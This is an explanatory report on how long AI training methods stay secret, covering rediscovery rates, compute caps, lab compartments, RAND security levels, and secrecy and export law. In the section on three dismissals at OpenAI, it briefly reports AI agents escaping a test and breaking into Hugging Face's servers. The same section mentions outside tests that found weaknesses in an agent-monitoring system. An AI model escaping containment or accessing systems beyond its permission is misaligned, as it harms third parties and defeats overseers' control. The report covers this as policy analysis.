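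In AI, researchers can measure how far followers trail the leaders by comparing the models each releases. The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into a single index, then notes when the leading model first reached a given score and when a follower matched it. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. A similar comparison in October 2025 found that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. Both averages can be right because the October comparison included American open models.

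These lags measure how long an advantage in finished models lasts, which may be longer or shorter than the time the methods behind them stay secret. Chinese companies have had fewer advanced chips, so they may understand a method months before they can use it on a large model. But the lag starts only when a developer releases a model, and the developer may have used the method privately for months by then. Distillation also lets a follower match a score without knowing the method. Together with Mansfield's survey, the figures suggest that ordinary commercial secrecy protects a method for between a few months and a year or two. A ban that stopped outsiders from publishing and selling models would presumably lengthen that period.

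### How much hardware a discovery needs

Outsiders can rediscover a training method only if they can run the experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how many chips that takes for 36 pre-training innovations used in two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3. For each innovation, Barnett added up the compute for all the experiments reported in the paper that introduced it, and recorded the combined speed of the chips. The transformer experiments took 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP on one machine with eight chips. A single H100 chip running at 40% of its top speed could do that much arithmetic in 28 hours.

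A cap of eight H100s, which fit in one server, would have ruled out only about half of the 36 innovations, as would a cap on total operations at the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Nine needed almost no compute, mostly because they are faster ways of doing the same calculation, and researchers can check them without training a model. Some of these nine still require many chips. For example, ZeRO, a method for spreading a training run across many machines, was tested on hardware as fast as about 50 H100s.

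Compute requirements are also rising. Among innovations that needed significant compute, the amount grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while hardware speed roughly doubled each year. If both trends continue, the typical innovation of 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s, and a cap of eight H100s would stop much more than half of that year's innovations. But part of the growth may only reflect researchers using whatever compute they have.

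Barnett's totals probably understate how much compute a discovery takes. Papers seldom report failed experiments, and the compute-heavy tests that confirm a method works in larger models often appear only in later papers. The study also leaves out post-training and whatever closed companies have kept secret. Researchers with few chips could use less compute, though, by running smaller experiments and abandoning bad ideas sooner. Barnett concludes that a cap on compute would need support from other measures, such as laws.

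If a hardware cap halved the rediscovery rate in the earlier example, from 0.5 to 0.25 a year, a secret known to 50 people would last 3.3 years on average instead of 1.8. The cap would have less effect if the most valuable methods took little compute to discover. The transformer, for example, was very valuable and took little compute to discover.

### Two refutations in ten days

AI systems can now make some independent rediscoveries. In October 2026, two companies' models separately refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption of theoretical computer science. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n variables can be set to true or false so that a list of conditions, each about three of them, all hold. Trying every combination takes 2<sup>n</sup> steps, and better algorithms had reduced this to about 2<sup>0.39n</sup>. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed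 the hypothesis in 1999. It states that for any algorithm, the number of steps must grow at least as fast as 2<sup>cn</sup> for some fixed c above zero.

On 26 October OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that the hypothesis is false. The running time of its algorithm, which Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, is roughly

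2<sup>O(n log log n / √log n)</sup>

The exponent grows more slowly than n, so for any fixed c it falls below cn once n is large enough. A day later Anthropic's *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presented another refutation. An internal research version of its Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input, writing 14 million tokens (pieces of words). If Anthropic had decided that day to keep the algorithm secret, the secret would have lasted ten days.

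Anthropic describes the two discoveries as independent and concurrent. Human researchers had failed to settle the question for 27 years, so two independent solutions in the same month would be very unlikely if ρ were constant. More likely, both companies' models became good enough at about the same time, and both companies tried them on famous problems. Similarly, in July an MIT doctoral student and two University of California cryptographers had separately proved the same result. Hall reports in *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem* that both efforts used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, though in different ways. Researchers who use the same tool are likely to make the same discoveries soon after it comes out.

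Such discoveries cost little. On 6 October OpenAI had released full or partial solutions to 372 open problems in mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates very roughly that each took 1 to 20 million tokens and cost $100 to $1,000. Anthropic's 14 million tokens fall within that range, but that total excludes whatever the company spent on problems its model failed to solve.

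Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) stresses that OpenAI's model solved less than 10% of the roughly 4,000 problems it attempted. But using this figure would overestimate how long a rival would take to rediscover a secret that a laboratory's own AI had found. One model has already solved that problem, so another model of similar ability is much more likely to solve it than to solve a random open problem. Outsiders whose models were years behind the laboratory's would not have this advantage.

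Once a proof is public, others quickly make it easier to understand. By 28 October the computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler version. A month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an 18-page elementary proof. Cook (2026) quotes them in *An elementary refutation of ETH* as saying that the main ideas were their own but that ChatGPT was "invaluable" in exploring approaches. All four researchers knew the answer and could read at least one proof, so they were not rediscovering a secret. But the speed of their simplifications means that a laboratory cannot count on a leaked method staying too complicated for outsiders to use.

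A training method is harder for AI agents to rediscover than a theorem because they have to test it by experiment. A computer can check the proof for OpenAI's 3-SAT algorithm without running the algorithm, and the proof is valid even though the algorithm has no practical use. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every combination unless the input has at least 2<sup>131071</sup> variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Nobody can write a similar proof that a change to a training recipe makes a model more capable, so an agent has to train models with and without the change and compare them. On Barnett's figures, it could do this with a single server for about half of past innovations, but the rest would take enough chips to risk attracting an inspector's attention.

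## Compartments and security levels inside a laboratory

A laboratory can make a secret last longer by telling fewer of its own people, though it cannot stop outsiders from making the same discovery. Compartments do this and also limit how much a single spy or stolen password can expose, but researchers learn less from their colleagues. The Manhattan Project tried both strict and loose compartments.

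### Groves's rule and Oppenheimer's exception

General Groves wanted everyone on the project to know what their own job required and nothing else. Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, notes that Groves considered the scientists' work crucial but only one of many components. Most of the others were factories, which can run on instructions. Groves also believed the rule saved time. He wrote in his memoirs that it made people "stick to their knitting", and Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* adds that he wanted scientists to avoid any research that would not help with the bomb.

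Factory workers could do their jobs well without knowing what the work was for. At Oak Ridge, young women, many just out of high school, operated the magnetic separators by watching a dial and turning a knob, without knowing the machines' purpose. Kenneth Nichols, the Army engineer who oversaw the plant, recalled that they beat a team of physicists in a production race because the physicists kept stopping to find out why the needle had moved.

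The rule was dangerous when the staff needed a fact from another compartment. The Army had told people at Oak Ridge roughly how much enriched uranium a bomb takes, but not that a much smaller amount can start a chain reaction when dissolved in water, which slows the neutrons. They were handling such solutions. Emilio Segrè, a physicist visiting from Los Alamos, noticed the problem, and Oppenheimer sent Richard Feynman to explain it to the plant's designers.

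Feynman also recalled that the soldiers who ran the punch-card calculators at Los Alamos solved three problems in nine months while secrecy kept them from knowing what the numbers meant. After Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to tell them, they solved nine problems in three months, nine times as fast. This is one man's recollection, and the group had also learned to run several problems at once. But Feynman says the soldiers thought of improvements themselves once they knew what the work was for.

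Oppenheimer insisted on an exception for his scientists. Those with a white badge could discuss the whole bomb, and they met at a weekly colloquium to hear about the other groups' progress. Groves disliked this but put up with it, partly because Los Alamos was in effect one large compartment, fenced off on a remote mesa, where censors read the mail and staff needed permission to travel.

The exception was most useful in the summer of 1944, when measurements showed that reactor-made plutonium would go off too early in the bomb planned for it. Oppenheimer told the staff in July and within weeks reorganized the laboratory around implosion. Scientists from other groups could switch to implosion work quickly because they already understood the problem.

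Open discussion at Los Alamos also gave spies access to more information. Fuchs, who worked there, could describe the whole plutonium bomb to the Soviets, while Koval, at Oak Ridge, reported on one component. But Fuchs worked on implosion, so he would have known the most valuable parts of the design even under Groves's rule of compartmentalization.

Leo Szilard thought compartments had slowed the project much more than Groves believed. He told a Senate committee in 1945 that the bomb could have been ready 18 months sooner if scientists working on separate parts of the uranium problem had been free to compare notes from 1940 on. Szilard and Groves detested each other, and most of the project's time went into building plants, so the figure is probably too high. If it is even roughly right, the delay was about as long as the time the Soviet Union saved by spying.

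### Five attackers and five levels

The RAND report on algorithmic insights turns Groves's idea into a set of graded security levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five kinds of attacker by the people, time and money they can devote to one operation, and describe the minimum security that would probably stop each kind.

| Level | Attacker | Resources for one operation | What changes in the laboratory |
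|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 | Ordinary protection for accounts and computers; any employee can read any research |
| 2 | Professional looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Teams share sensitive work only with colleagues who need it; exit procedures for departing staff; protection for whistleblowers |
| 3 | Criminal group, industrial spy or insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million (an insider has less money but better access) | Formal sensitivity labels and named compartments; a program to detect insider threats; no personal devices for research |
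| 4 | Routine operation by a leading intelligence agency | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Isolated networks; separate encryption keys for each compartment; shielded rooms; limits on travel and remote work; review of staff publications |
| 5 | Top-priority operation by one of the strongest states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Isolated, hardened buildings; government-cleared staff; no remote work; possibly housing on site |

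Each level includes everything below it. The most capable countries can run more than 100 level 4 operations a year, which at $10 million each would cost over $1 billion. A licensed laboratory would hold methods that nobody else was allowed to develop, so it should expect to be a target of one of them every year. Even for level 5, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say only that someone could plausibly claim it stops most top-priority operations.

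The RAND team illustrates the levels with an invented company that has found a cheaper way to train models. Dr. Chen, who selects training data on another team, needs to know how the savings depend on the data. With no protection, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 1, which the RAND team labels current best practice, Chen opens the other team's files and reads the recipe. Any other employee, or anyone who stole an employee's password, could do the same.

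At level 2 Chen asks her manager, and the other team sends a summary of how the savings vary with the data. At level 3 the two teams are in separate compartments, each with a code name and its own nondisclosure agreement. Someone cleared for the recipe writes a summary that leaves out the technique. Software logs the transfer and alerts the security staff because nothing has passed between these compartments before. At level 4 two people must approve the request, and the summary carries a hidden mark unique to Chen so that investigators can trace a leaked copy to her.

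At level 5, Chen doesn't know who works on the recipe. She sends her question through administrators who are not cleared to understand it. Two researchers in another building write the answer, a security officer reviews it, and two people carry it over by hand. A spy who recruited Chen would get the summary, but would have to recruit somebody else to get the recipe. However, Chen gets an answer only to the question she thought to ask. If she had read the recipe, she might have seen that a different question mattered more.

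Level 5 would also make it hard to run a laboratory internationally. In RAND's version, everyone with access to the most sensitive insights holds a clearance from the same country, and the laboratory does not routinely share those insights with foreign staff or governments. The international institution that Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis propose would have to break this rule or agree on a common vetting system. Either way, it would have to plan ahead, because clearing staff and building suitable facilities can take years.

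### What the expert ratings are worth

The scheme rests largely on the judgment of the 20 experts at RAND's May 2025 workshop, half of whom took part remotely in their own time. The RAND team also interviewed eight experts at length and searched the literature. It listed 44 routes of attack in nine categories. Thirty-eight came from RAND's 2024 report on protecting model weights. The other six were added mostly because people can give away an idea by talking about it or leaving it on a screen.

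The experts worried most about human sources, including recruited insiders, planted job candidates and employees who say too much at a conference. They thought that even an amateur could exploit some weaknesses, such as exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. They agreed that compartments are essential, and they also agreed on what the two lowest security levels should contain.

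Participants disagreed about physical protection. Some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the money, while most of those with an intelligence background considered them essential against a state. Participants also disagreed about measures that slow research down. Most on both sides accepted that the threat was real and that strict security would be expensive, but they disagreed about whether a given company's secrets justified the expense.

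The scores are less reliable than the order of concerns. The experts answered yes or no to whether each attacker could use each route, and the RAND team combined the answers and converted them to a scale from 1 to 5. A high score therefore means that many experts thought an attack was possible, not that it was likely to succeed. If all 20 experts answered and half said yes, the score would be near 3, with a margin of error of almost one point either way. The report refers readers to an appendix for the full scores, but that appendix is about compartments.

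Eight of the experts came from security engineering or security leadership and three specialized in human intelligence, but only one was an AI researcher and one an AI safety specialist. The group was therefore better qualified to judge how secrets get out than how restrictions would affect research. Nobody has tested the five levels by attacking laboratories that follow them. The concern about people is easier to accept because it fits the cases of A. Q. Khan, Linwei Ding and the atomic spies, none of whom needed to defeat a computer system.

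### How secure the companies are in 2026

Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote an internal memo in 2023 warning that the company's security was far too weak to keep out foreign spies. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. That June he published a long essay arguing that the leading AI companies protected their algorithmic secrets about as well as an ordinary startup. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #8*, took the warning seriously but noted that readers had heard only Aschenbrenner's side. In July, *The New York Times* reported that a hacker had got into an internal OpenAI discussion forum in early 2023 and taken details about the design of the company's technology.

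Security has become tighter since then. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had put its most sensitive projects into closed groups. While o1 was in development, staff were supposed to check that a colleague belonged to the project before talking about it in a shared office. The company also kept some technology on isolated computers and installed fingerprint readers. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter protection for the weights of its strongest model, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems, but said this standard was not meant to stop the most capable states or sophisticated insiders.

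Companies also leak information by accident. In January 2025 security researchers found an open DeepSeek database containing more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret access keys. Within one week in March 2026, Anthropic left a draft announcement of its unreleased Mythos model where outsiders could find it, then published the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code, in a routine update. Copies of the code, about half a million lines long, spread online within hours. Anthropic attributed both accidents to human error. No weights leaked, but the RAND team counts the software that turns a model into a working agent as an algorithmic insight, and Claude Code was a complete and tested example.

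In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of hiding a recorder in an executive conference room. *Saudi national accused of planting recording device in OpenAI executive conference room* (Compton and Casiano, 2026) reports that the company used the room for highly confidential meetings about research and product plans. The engineer, a Saudi national, joined in 2025, according to *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI said an employee had planted the device a few days before it was found, according to *FBI Arrests Saudi OpenAI Employee For Planting Recording Device In Conference Room* (Slashdot, 2026). No court has yet decided whether the accusation is true.

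If it is, OpenAI noticed within days, while Google took many months in Ding's case. The choice of room also shows a weakness of compartments. Executives have to hear about every project to decide between them, so their meetings bring together information the company otherwise keeps separate.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most leading developers may already have the measures in levels 1 and 2, and that a normal company could reach level 3. The reports about OpenAI describe a few measures from levels 3 and 4, but outsiders cannot tell how consistently any company applies them. Nothing public suggests that a leading company is close to level 5.

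### What tight compartments cost

Compartments reduce the number of people who might catch a mistake. Suppose that each researcher who reads about an experiment has a 1% chance of spotting a hidden flaw, independently of the others. If k people read it,

chance that somebody spots the flaw = 1 − 0.99<sup>k</sup>

With 500 readers, the chance that at least one notices the flaw is 99%. If the laboratory splits its staff into ten compartments of 50, the chance falls to 39%. Real readers differ, and a few well-chosen reviewers can be worth hundreds of random ones. But whoever chooses them must know what kind of flaw to look for, and nobody at Oak Ridge knew until Segrè happened to visit. A laboratory that studies dangerous agents has particular reason to worry about flaws it did not expect.

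Some of the stricter measures interfere with research more directly. Level 4 includes planting false details in documents so that a leak can be traced to its source, which is a problem when colleagues may build on those details. At level 5, nobody may belong to two of the most sensitive compartments at once. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues admit that this is especially hard in AI, where researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. For example, a transformer with a better training method and better data is worth more than any of the three alone, and someone has to try them together.

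AI agents make compartments harder to maintain. A programming assistant works best if it can read all of a laboratory's code, but it may then reveal one team's method while helping another. Level 4 bans assistants that run on outside computers. This keeps the code inside the laboratory, but an assistant running there could still pass methods between teams. The laboratory could give each compartment its own copy of the agent, with access only to that compartment's files, but each copy would then be unable to draw on work from the rest of the laboratory, just like the people using it.

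### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A month earlier *The Information* had published an article about the design of OpenAI's new Astra model. The design reportedly improves performance but makes the model's reasoning harder for people to follow. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which relays an investigation by *The Wall Street Journal*, says OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak. In September security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing design details to Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher outside the company.

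OpenAI said it had found clear violations of its rules on sensitive information, and that the dismissals of three safety researchers "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It has not said publicly what information was involved. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) reports that some of the researchers had set their messages to disappear on Signal, an app OpenAI had not approved, but that the company said this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

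The researchers deny breaking any rules and, in a joint letter, deny being the source of the article. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) gives the reasons they say they heard for their firing. Korbak says OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had asked METR to investigate an incident in which its AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She says the company had given her access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. Balesni believes all three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. According to their letter, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing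 it.

Three people heard different reasons, as one would expect whether OpenAI had found several separate violations or had gone looking for pretexts. Outsiders cannot tell which without the messages. A company must be able to investigate a real leak, and the RAND team's level 2 includes a ban on insecure channels. But level 2 also includes protection for whistleblowers, and according to the letter, current employees are now afraid to speak up.

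The dispute is difficult because the alleged secret seems to have been both a valuable method and a safety problem. Competitors would want to know how Astra's design improves performance, and evaluators would want to know about the design because it hides the model's reasoning. In September Senator Blumenthal (2026) had written to OpenAI about reports that it was restricting independent audits and that Astra was harder to audit than earlier models. The dismissed researchers fear that OpenAI will now use their case to end its work with METR or to give outside evaluators much less access.

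That access had been useful. Over three weeks in July and August, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR reported weaknesses in the older version it examined. OpenAI replied that it had fixed those affecting the version in use, but METR had not checked the fixes, so the public has only OpenAI's claim that it made them. OpenAI said in October that it was completing contracts with outside assessors.

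The researchers want OpenAI to keep its promise to place outside evaluators inside the company. A licensed laboratory could also bring in outside evaluators and subject them to its own vetting and travel limits. Staff would need written rules on what they may tell the evaluators, so that they could answer honestly without wondering whether they were leaking secrets. The evaluators would still have to see work across compartments, because a danger can come from combining two teams' work, but RAND's level 5 would forbid this for the most sensitive research. The laboratory would have to make an exception for them, as Groves did for Oppenheimer's scientists, and accept the risk that a spy among them could take more than almost anyone else.

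## Classification and secrecy law

A company can dismiss a researcher who breaks its secrecy rules, but only a government can claim legal power over an outsider who makes the same discovery. The United States claimed this power for nuclear weapons in 1946, and people who want to restrict AI research often cite this as a precedent.

### Ordinary secrets and born secrets

Most American government secrets are secret because an official decided to classify them. Under an executive order, the official judges how much disclosure would harm national security and marks the information Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. The official also sets a date or event that will end the secrecy, though an agency can extend it. The order covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so it doesn't stop a physicist who works out the same fact independently from publishing it.

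Nuclear information has had its own secrecy system since 1946, when the Atomic Energy Act moved the bomb program from the Army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. Quist, in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, calls the Act the first American statute to set up a program for restricting the spread of information. An early draft had put more weight on sharing research, but Congress tightened it after news broke in February 1946 of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. The final Act created a category called Restricted Data, which covered "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", the production of fissile material, or its use for power, except data the Commission released.

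Information that fits the definition of Restricted Data is classified without anyone having to classify it, no matter who discovered it. It is "born classified", in the words of a text from the Federation of American Scientists, or more commonly "born secret". Alex Wellerstein wrote in a 2022 essay, quoted in Cliffipedia's *Born secret*, that over the years officials took the words "all data" very literally and applied them to people who had never worked for the government.

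Wellerstein's 2021 history of American nuclear secrecy, *Restricted Data*, describes the case of KMS Industries, a private company in Michigan. Around 1969 its physicist Keith Brueckner worked out a way to start nuclear fusion by firing lasers at small pellets of fuel. The calculations resembled those for a hydrogen bomb, and the Commission declared them Restricted Data. Brueckner had also advised the Commission, so it was hard to say how much of the idea came from secrets he already knew, but this made no difference under the Act. KMS eventually got permission to continue at its own expense, under the Commission's secrecy rules.

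The Department of Energy now has the power to declassify Restricted Data, but it needs the Defense Department's agreement for data that mainly concerns military use. Other classified information can be declassified automatically after a set period, while Restricted Data stays classified until somebody reviews it and decides to declassify it.

The 1946 Act left almost no room for private industry. By 1954 Congress wanted companies to build nuclear power plants, and a new Atomic Energy Act let them see Restricted Data once their staff had security clearances. It also relaxed the test for what the Commission could publish, from information that would not adversely affect national defense to information that posed no "undue risk". The information given to companies stayed secret, but more people were allowed to use it, much as a licensed AI laboratory would be allowed to do research forbidden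 to everyone else.

### The hydrogen bomb article

The born-secret rule faced its strongest test in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer without a security clearance, had spent months finding out how a hydrogen bomb works. He toured weapons plants, interviewed employees and scientists, and read encyclopedia articles, including one by Edward Teller, who helped invent the bomb. Morland opposed nuclear weapons and thought secrecy kept the public out of the debate about them. *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print his article under the title "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It—Why We're Telling It".

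A draft reached the Department of Energy, which offered to rewrite the parts it considered Restricted Data. The editors refused, and the government went to court. It argued that even if the individual facts were public, Morland had combined them in a way that revealed a secret.

Eight years earlier the government had lost a similar case. *The New York Times* had obtained the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, and the Supreme Court let the newspaper publish them. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government could stop publication only if it would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation. Judge Robert Warren thought Morland's article might meet this test. Unlike the Pentagon Papers, it explained how a weapon worked, and the Atomic Energy Act expressly allowed courts to forbid such disclosures. In March 1979 Warren ordered the magazine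 not to print it.

The order did not keep the secret for long. Four physicists at Argonne National Laboratory, who later described the case in *Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981), complained to a senator that the government's statements in court had confirmed sensitive parts of the article. The Department of Energy classified their letter. In May a researcher for the defense found a report with detailed bomb information on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, where officials had put it by mistake. Then a California computer programmer worked out his own account of the bomb and sent it to another senator in a long letter, which a small newspaper in Madison published on 16 September 1979. The government dropped the case the next day because it no longer had a secret to protect, and *The Progressive* printed the article in November.

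No higher court ruled on the case. According to the encyclopedia article *Born secret*, many analysts had expected the Supreme Court to strike down the born-secret rule if it got the chance. Courts have still not settled whether the government can own a secret that a private person worked out alone, or whether public facts can become secret when somebody combines them. Mark and Scher (2025) point out in *Governing AI R&D* that Warren's ruling does not bind other courts, and that no other case has directly tested the rule against the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

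### Secret patents

The government can also bar a private inventor who applies for a patent from disclosing the invention. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office shows sensitive applications to military and other agencies. If the head of an agency considers disclosure harmful to national security, the Patent Office must issue a secrecy order, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025). It then neither publishes the application nor grants the patent. An inventor who discloses the invention anyway risks two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. Each order lasts a year, but the agency can renew it indefinitely.

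The number of secrecy orders is growing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* lists 45 new orders in fiscal year 2020 and 356 in fiscal year 2024. At the end of fiscal year 2024, 6,471 orders were in force. *Your patent sucks* (Hansen, 2026), a talk by a patent attorney, gives a more recent total of 6,543. About 40% of the new orders in 2024 were of the mildest type, which mainly keeps an invention from going abroad.

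Most orders cover work that the government paid for or had some other stake in. The rest, known as "John Doe" orders, apply to private inventors. There were none in 2024 and, by Hansen's count, 18 in 2025. The Federation of American Scientists (2013) considered these orders especially open to challenge under the First Amendment, but found no sign that anyone had brought such a case.

Invention secrecy would do little to contain AI methods, because it applies only to people who apply for patents. AI companies that keep their training methods as trade secrets never show them to the Patent Office, and neither do researchers who post their methods online.

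### What wartime secrecy did to invention

During the Second World War, the Patent Office issued secrecy orders for roughly one in 25 applications, compared with about one in 5,000 between 2005 and 2015. It issued around 11,200 wartime orders in all, for inventions such as radar, synthetic rubber and cipher machines, and canceled nearly all of them on 30 November 1945. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used this sudden cancellation to measure the effects of the secrecy.

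Gross, an economist at Duke University, found 8,475 of the secret applications in the records of three wartime agencies and matched them with the 2.5 million American patents granted from 1920 to 1979. A simple comparison of secret and ordinary patents would mislead, because officials chose the more important inventions. Gross therefore compared inventions that were secret for different lengths of time. An application from 1940 could have spent five years under an order, and one from 1945 only a few months. For each year, Gross compared secret patents with ordinary ones in the same technical field, and then calculated

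effect of shorter secrecy = (secret − ordinary, filed in 1945) − (secret − ordinary, filed in 1940)

The number of times later patents cited an invention is a rough measure of how much others built on it. Among companies without wartime research contracts, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a citation than those from 1940. The gap was largest for inventions made three or four years after the original, and it faded later. Long secrecy seems to have prevented a generation of follow-up inventions, but the ideas were not permanently lost.

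Companies that received many secrecy orders were more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. Small companies without government contracts reacted most strongly. Some may have turned to trade secrets instead of giving up the research, though Gross doubts this because large companies would then have reacted more.

Secrecy also kept products off the market. Gross searched the catalogs of the chemical company Du Pont for new chemical terms from wartime patents. About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents appeared there, but in 1944 and 1946 almost none of the terms from secret patents did. By 1949 the difference had disappeared.

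To test whether the secrecy orders prevented leaks, Gross traced 1,143 new words from the titles of wartime patents through other patents and through millions of books scanned by Google. Until 1945, words from secret patents spread no faster than the others, but their use jumped once the orders ended. This is good evidence that the inventions stayed out of print, although other wartime security rules probably helped. Tracing words in print can't show what spies took. Gross also excluded patents from the Manhattan Project, the program known to have lost the most to spies. Those patents stayed secret after 1945.

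Inventors with wartime research contracts showed no measurable loss of citations. They could ask for permission to share secret inventions with approved manufacturers, and they had the government as a customer. This is encouraging for a licensed laboratory, which could similarly share results with other authorized researchers. For inventors without such contracts, secrecy removed the reward for inventing. Gross considers this a drawback, but a government that wanted to discourage outside research on general agents would see it as a benefit.

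### Exports that never leave the country

American export law restricts knowledge as well as goods. If an engineer in California shows a foreign colleague controlled technical data, the law treats this as an export to the colleague's home country. The engineer's company needs a license for this "deemed export" if it would need one to send the data to that country. The rule does not cover American citizens or permanent residents, so it does not stop secrets from passing between American companies.

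US export control law has a large exemption for fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. Technology from such research is exempt if the researchers intend to publish it and have not accepted secrecy restrictions. The exemption follows a policy President Reagan set in 1985, under which the government should leave the results of fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible and classify any it has to control.

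The exemption protects universities, but it would be a serious gap in a ban on AI agents. A company that keeps a training method secret may need a license to explain it to a foreign employee, but if its researchers had developed the method for open publication, they could share it with anyone. An independent group would keep the exemption even if a licensed laboratory working on the same problem lost it by reviewing its papers for secrets.

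The American government has done little so far to control AI methods. In January 2025 the Commerce Department extended export controls to the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The rule did not cover training methods, and in May the department announced that it would withdraw the rule. Agencies can classify AI research that they pay for or control. But Mark and Scher found in September 2025 that no agency had the authority to classify private AI research, and they expect courts to insist that Congress grant it explicitly.

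### What Article VIII would forbid

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require such a law in every member country. Its Article VIII restricts research on:

- training methods for general-purpose AI that would make models significantly more capable or much cheaper to train;
- ways to train models across scattered computers, or to get around the agreement's limits on training compute;
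- better manufacturing of AI chips;
- faster or more efficient chip designs.

Research on a particular application, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, stays legal as long as it does not advance general abilities. The agreement covers every approach to AI, since a ban on improving only today's methods might push researchers toward others.

An international Research Controls division would sort this research into Controlled work, which it could review, and Banned work, which governments would have to prevent. Governments could not support Banned research in any way, including by teaching or publishing it. This rule is meant to deal with projects split between countries, such as when a company in one country has an employee in a second who runs chips in a third.

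Each member country would send a representative to the division, which would answer researchers' questions about the boundaries and could change those boundaries. The draft gives no test for whether a project is Controlled or Banned, so the division would have wide discretion. That discretion would make it easier to respond to new discoveries, but harder for researchers to know in advance what is legal.

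The draft agreement cites the Atomic Energy Act as its precedent, but it restricts an activity more than a body of facts. The Act covered all data about atomic weapons, while Article VIII mainly covers improvements, so a professor could presumably still teach the transformer but not a secret method that made it ten times cheaper to train. Because someone might discover such a method by accident, Article IX requires each country to set up a secure way to report and contain accidental discoveries. It also proposes interviews with former AI researchers, checks on where they work, and American and Chinese auditors inside organizations whose work is hard to distinguish from restricted research.

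### China's draft export controls

China has gone further than the United States in proposing to control AI know-how, though its proposal covers only exports. On 16 October 2026 it published a draft that would add 40 technologies to its export control list, 23 of them in AI. Of the 40, 14 would be banned from export and 26 would need a license. The banned technologies would include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defense, the central government or critical infrastructure, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

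Under China's draft export controls, installing a model that contains restricted technology on computers abroad would count as an export, but letting foreigners use the model over the internet would not, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft exempts technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry describes the revision as routine and not directed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). Although the list is still a draft, companies have had to register some transfers in advance since the day it was published, EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports.

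The exemption for public technology is sensible, because requiring a license can't take back a paper that foreigners have already read. But the exemption means the controls work only if officials act before publication. Because online access stays unrestricted, foreign companies could still distill Chinese models. The draft also doesn't stop methods from spreading among Chinese companies, as a ban on general agents would have to.

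### Can AI research be born secret?

The born-secret rule had three advantages in 1946. Most people who knew how to build a bomb already worked for the government under secrecy rules. The subject was narrow, and few people had any use for the details of a bomb except to build one. And someone who learned the secret still needed uranium or plutonium, which were hard to produce and under government control.

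AI researchers are much more numerous, and most work for private companies. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced models. Around 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions know the basics. If 99% obeyed the law, about 50 of the company staff and 700 of the conference attendees would still be doing forbidden work. Many could work with little equipment, since eight advanced chips would have been enough for about half of the past training innovations that Barnett studied.

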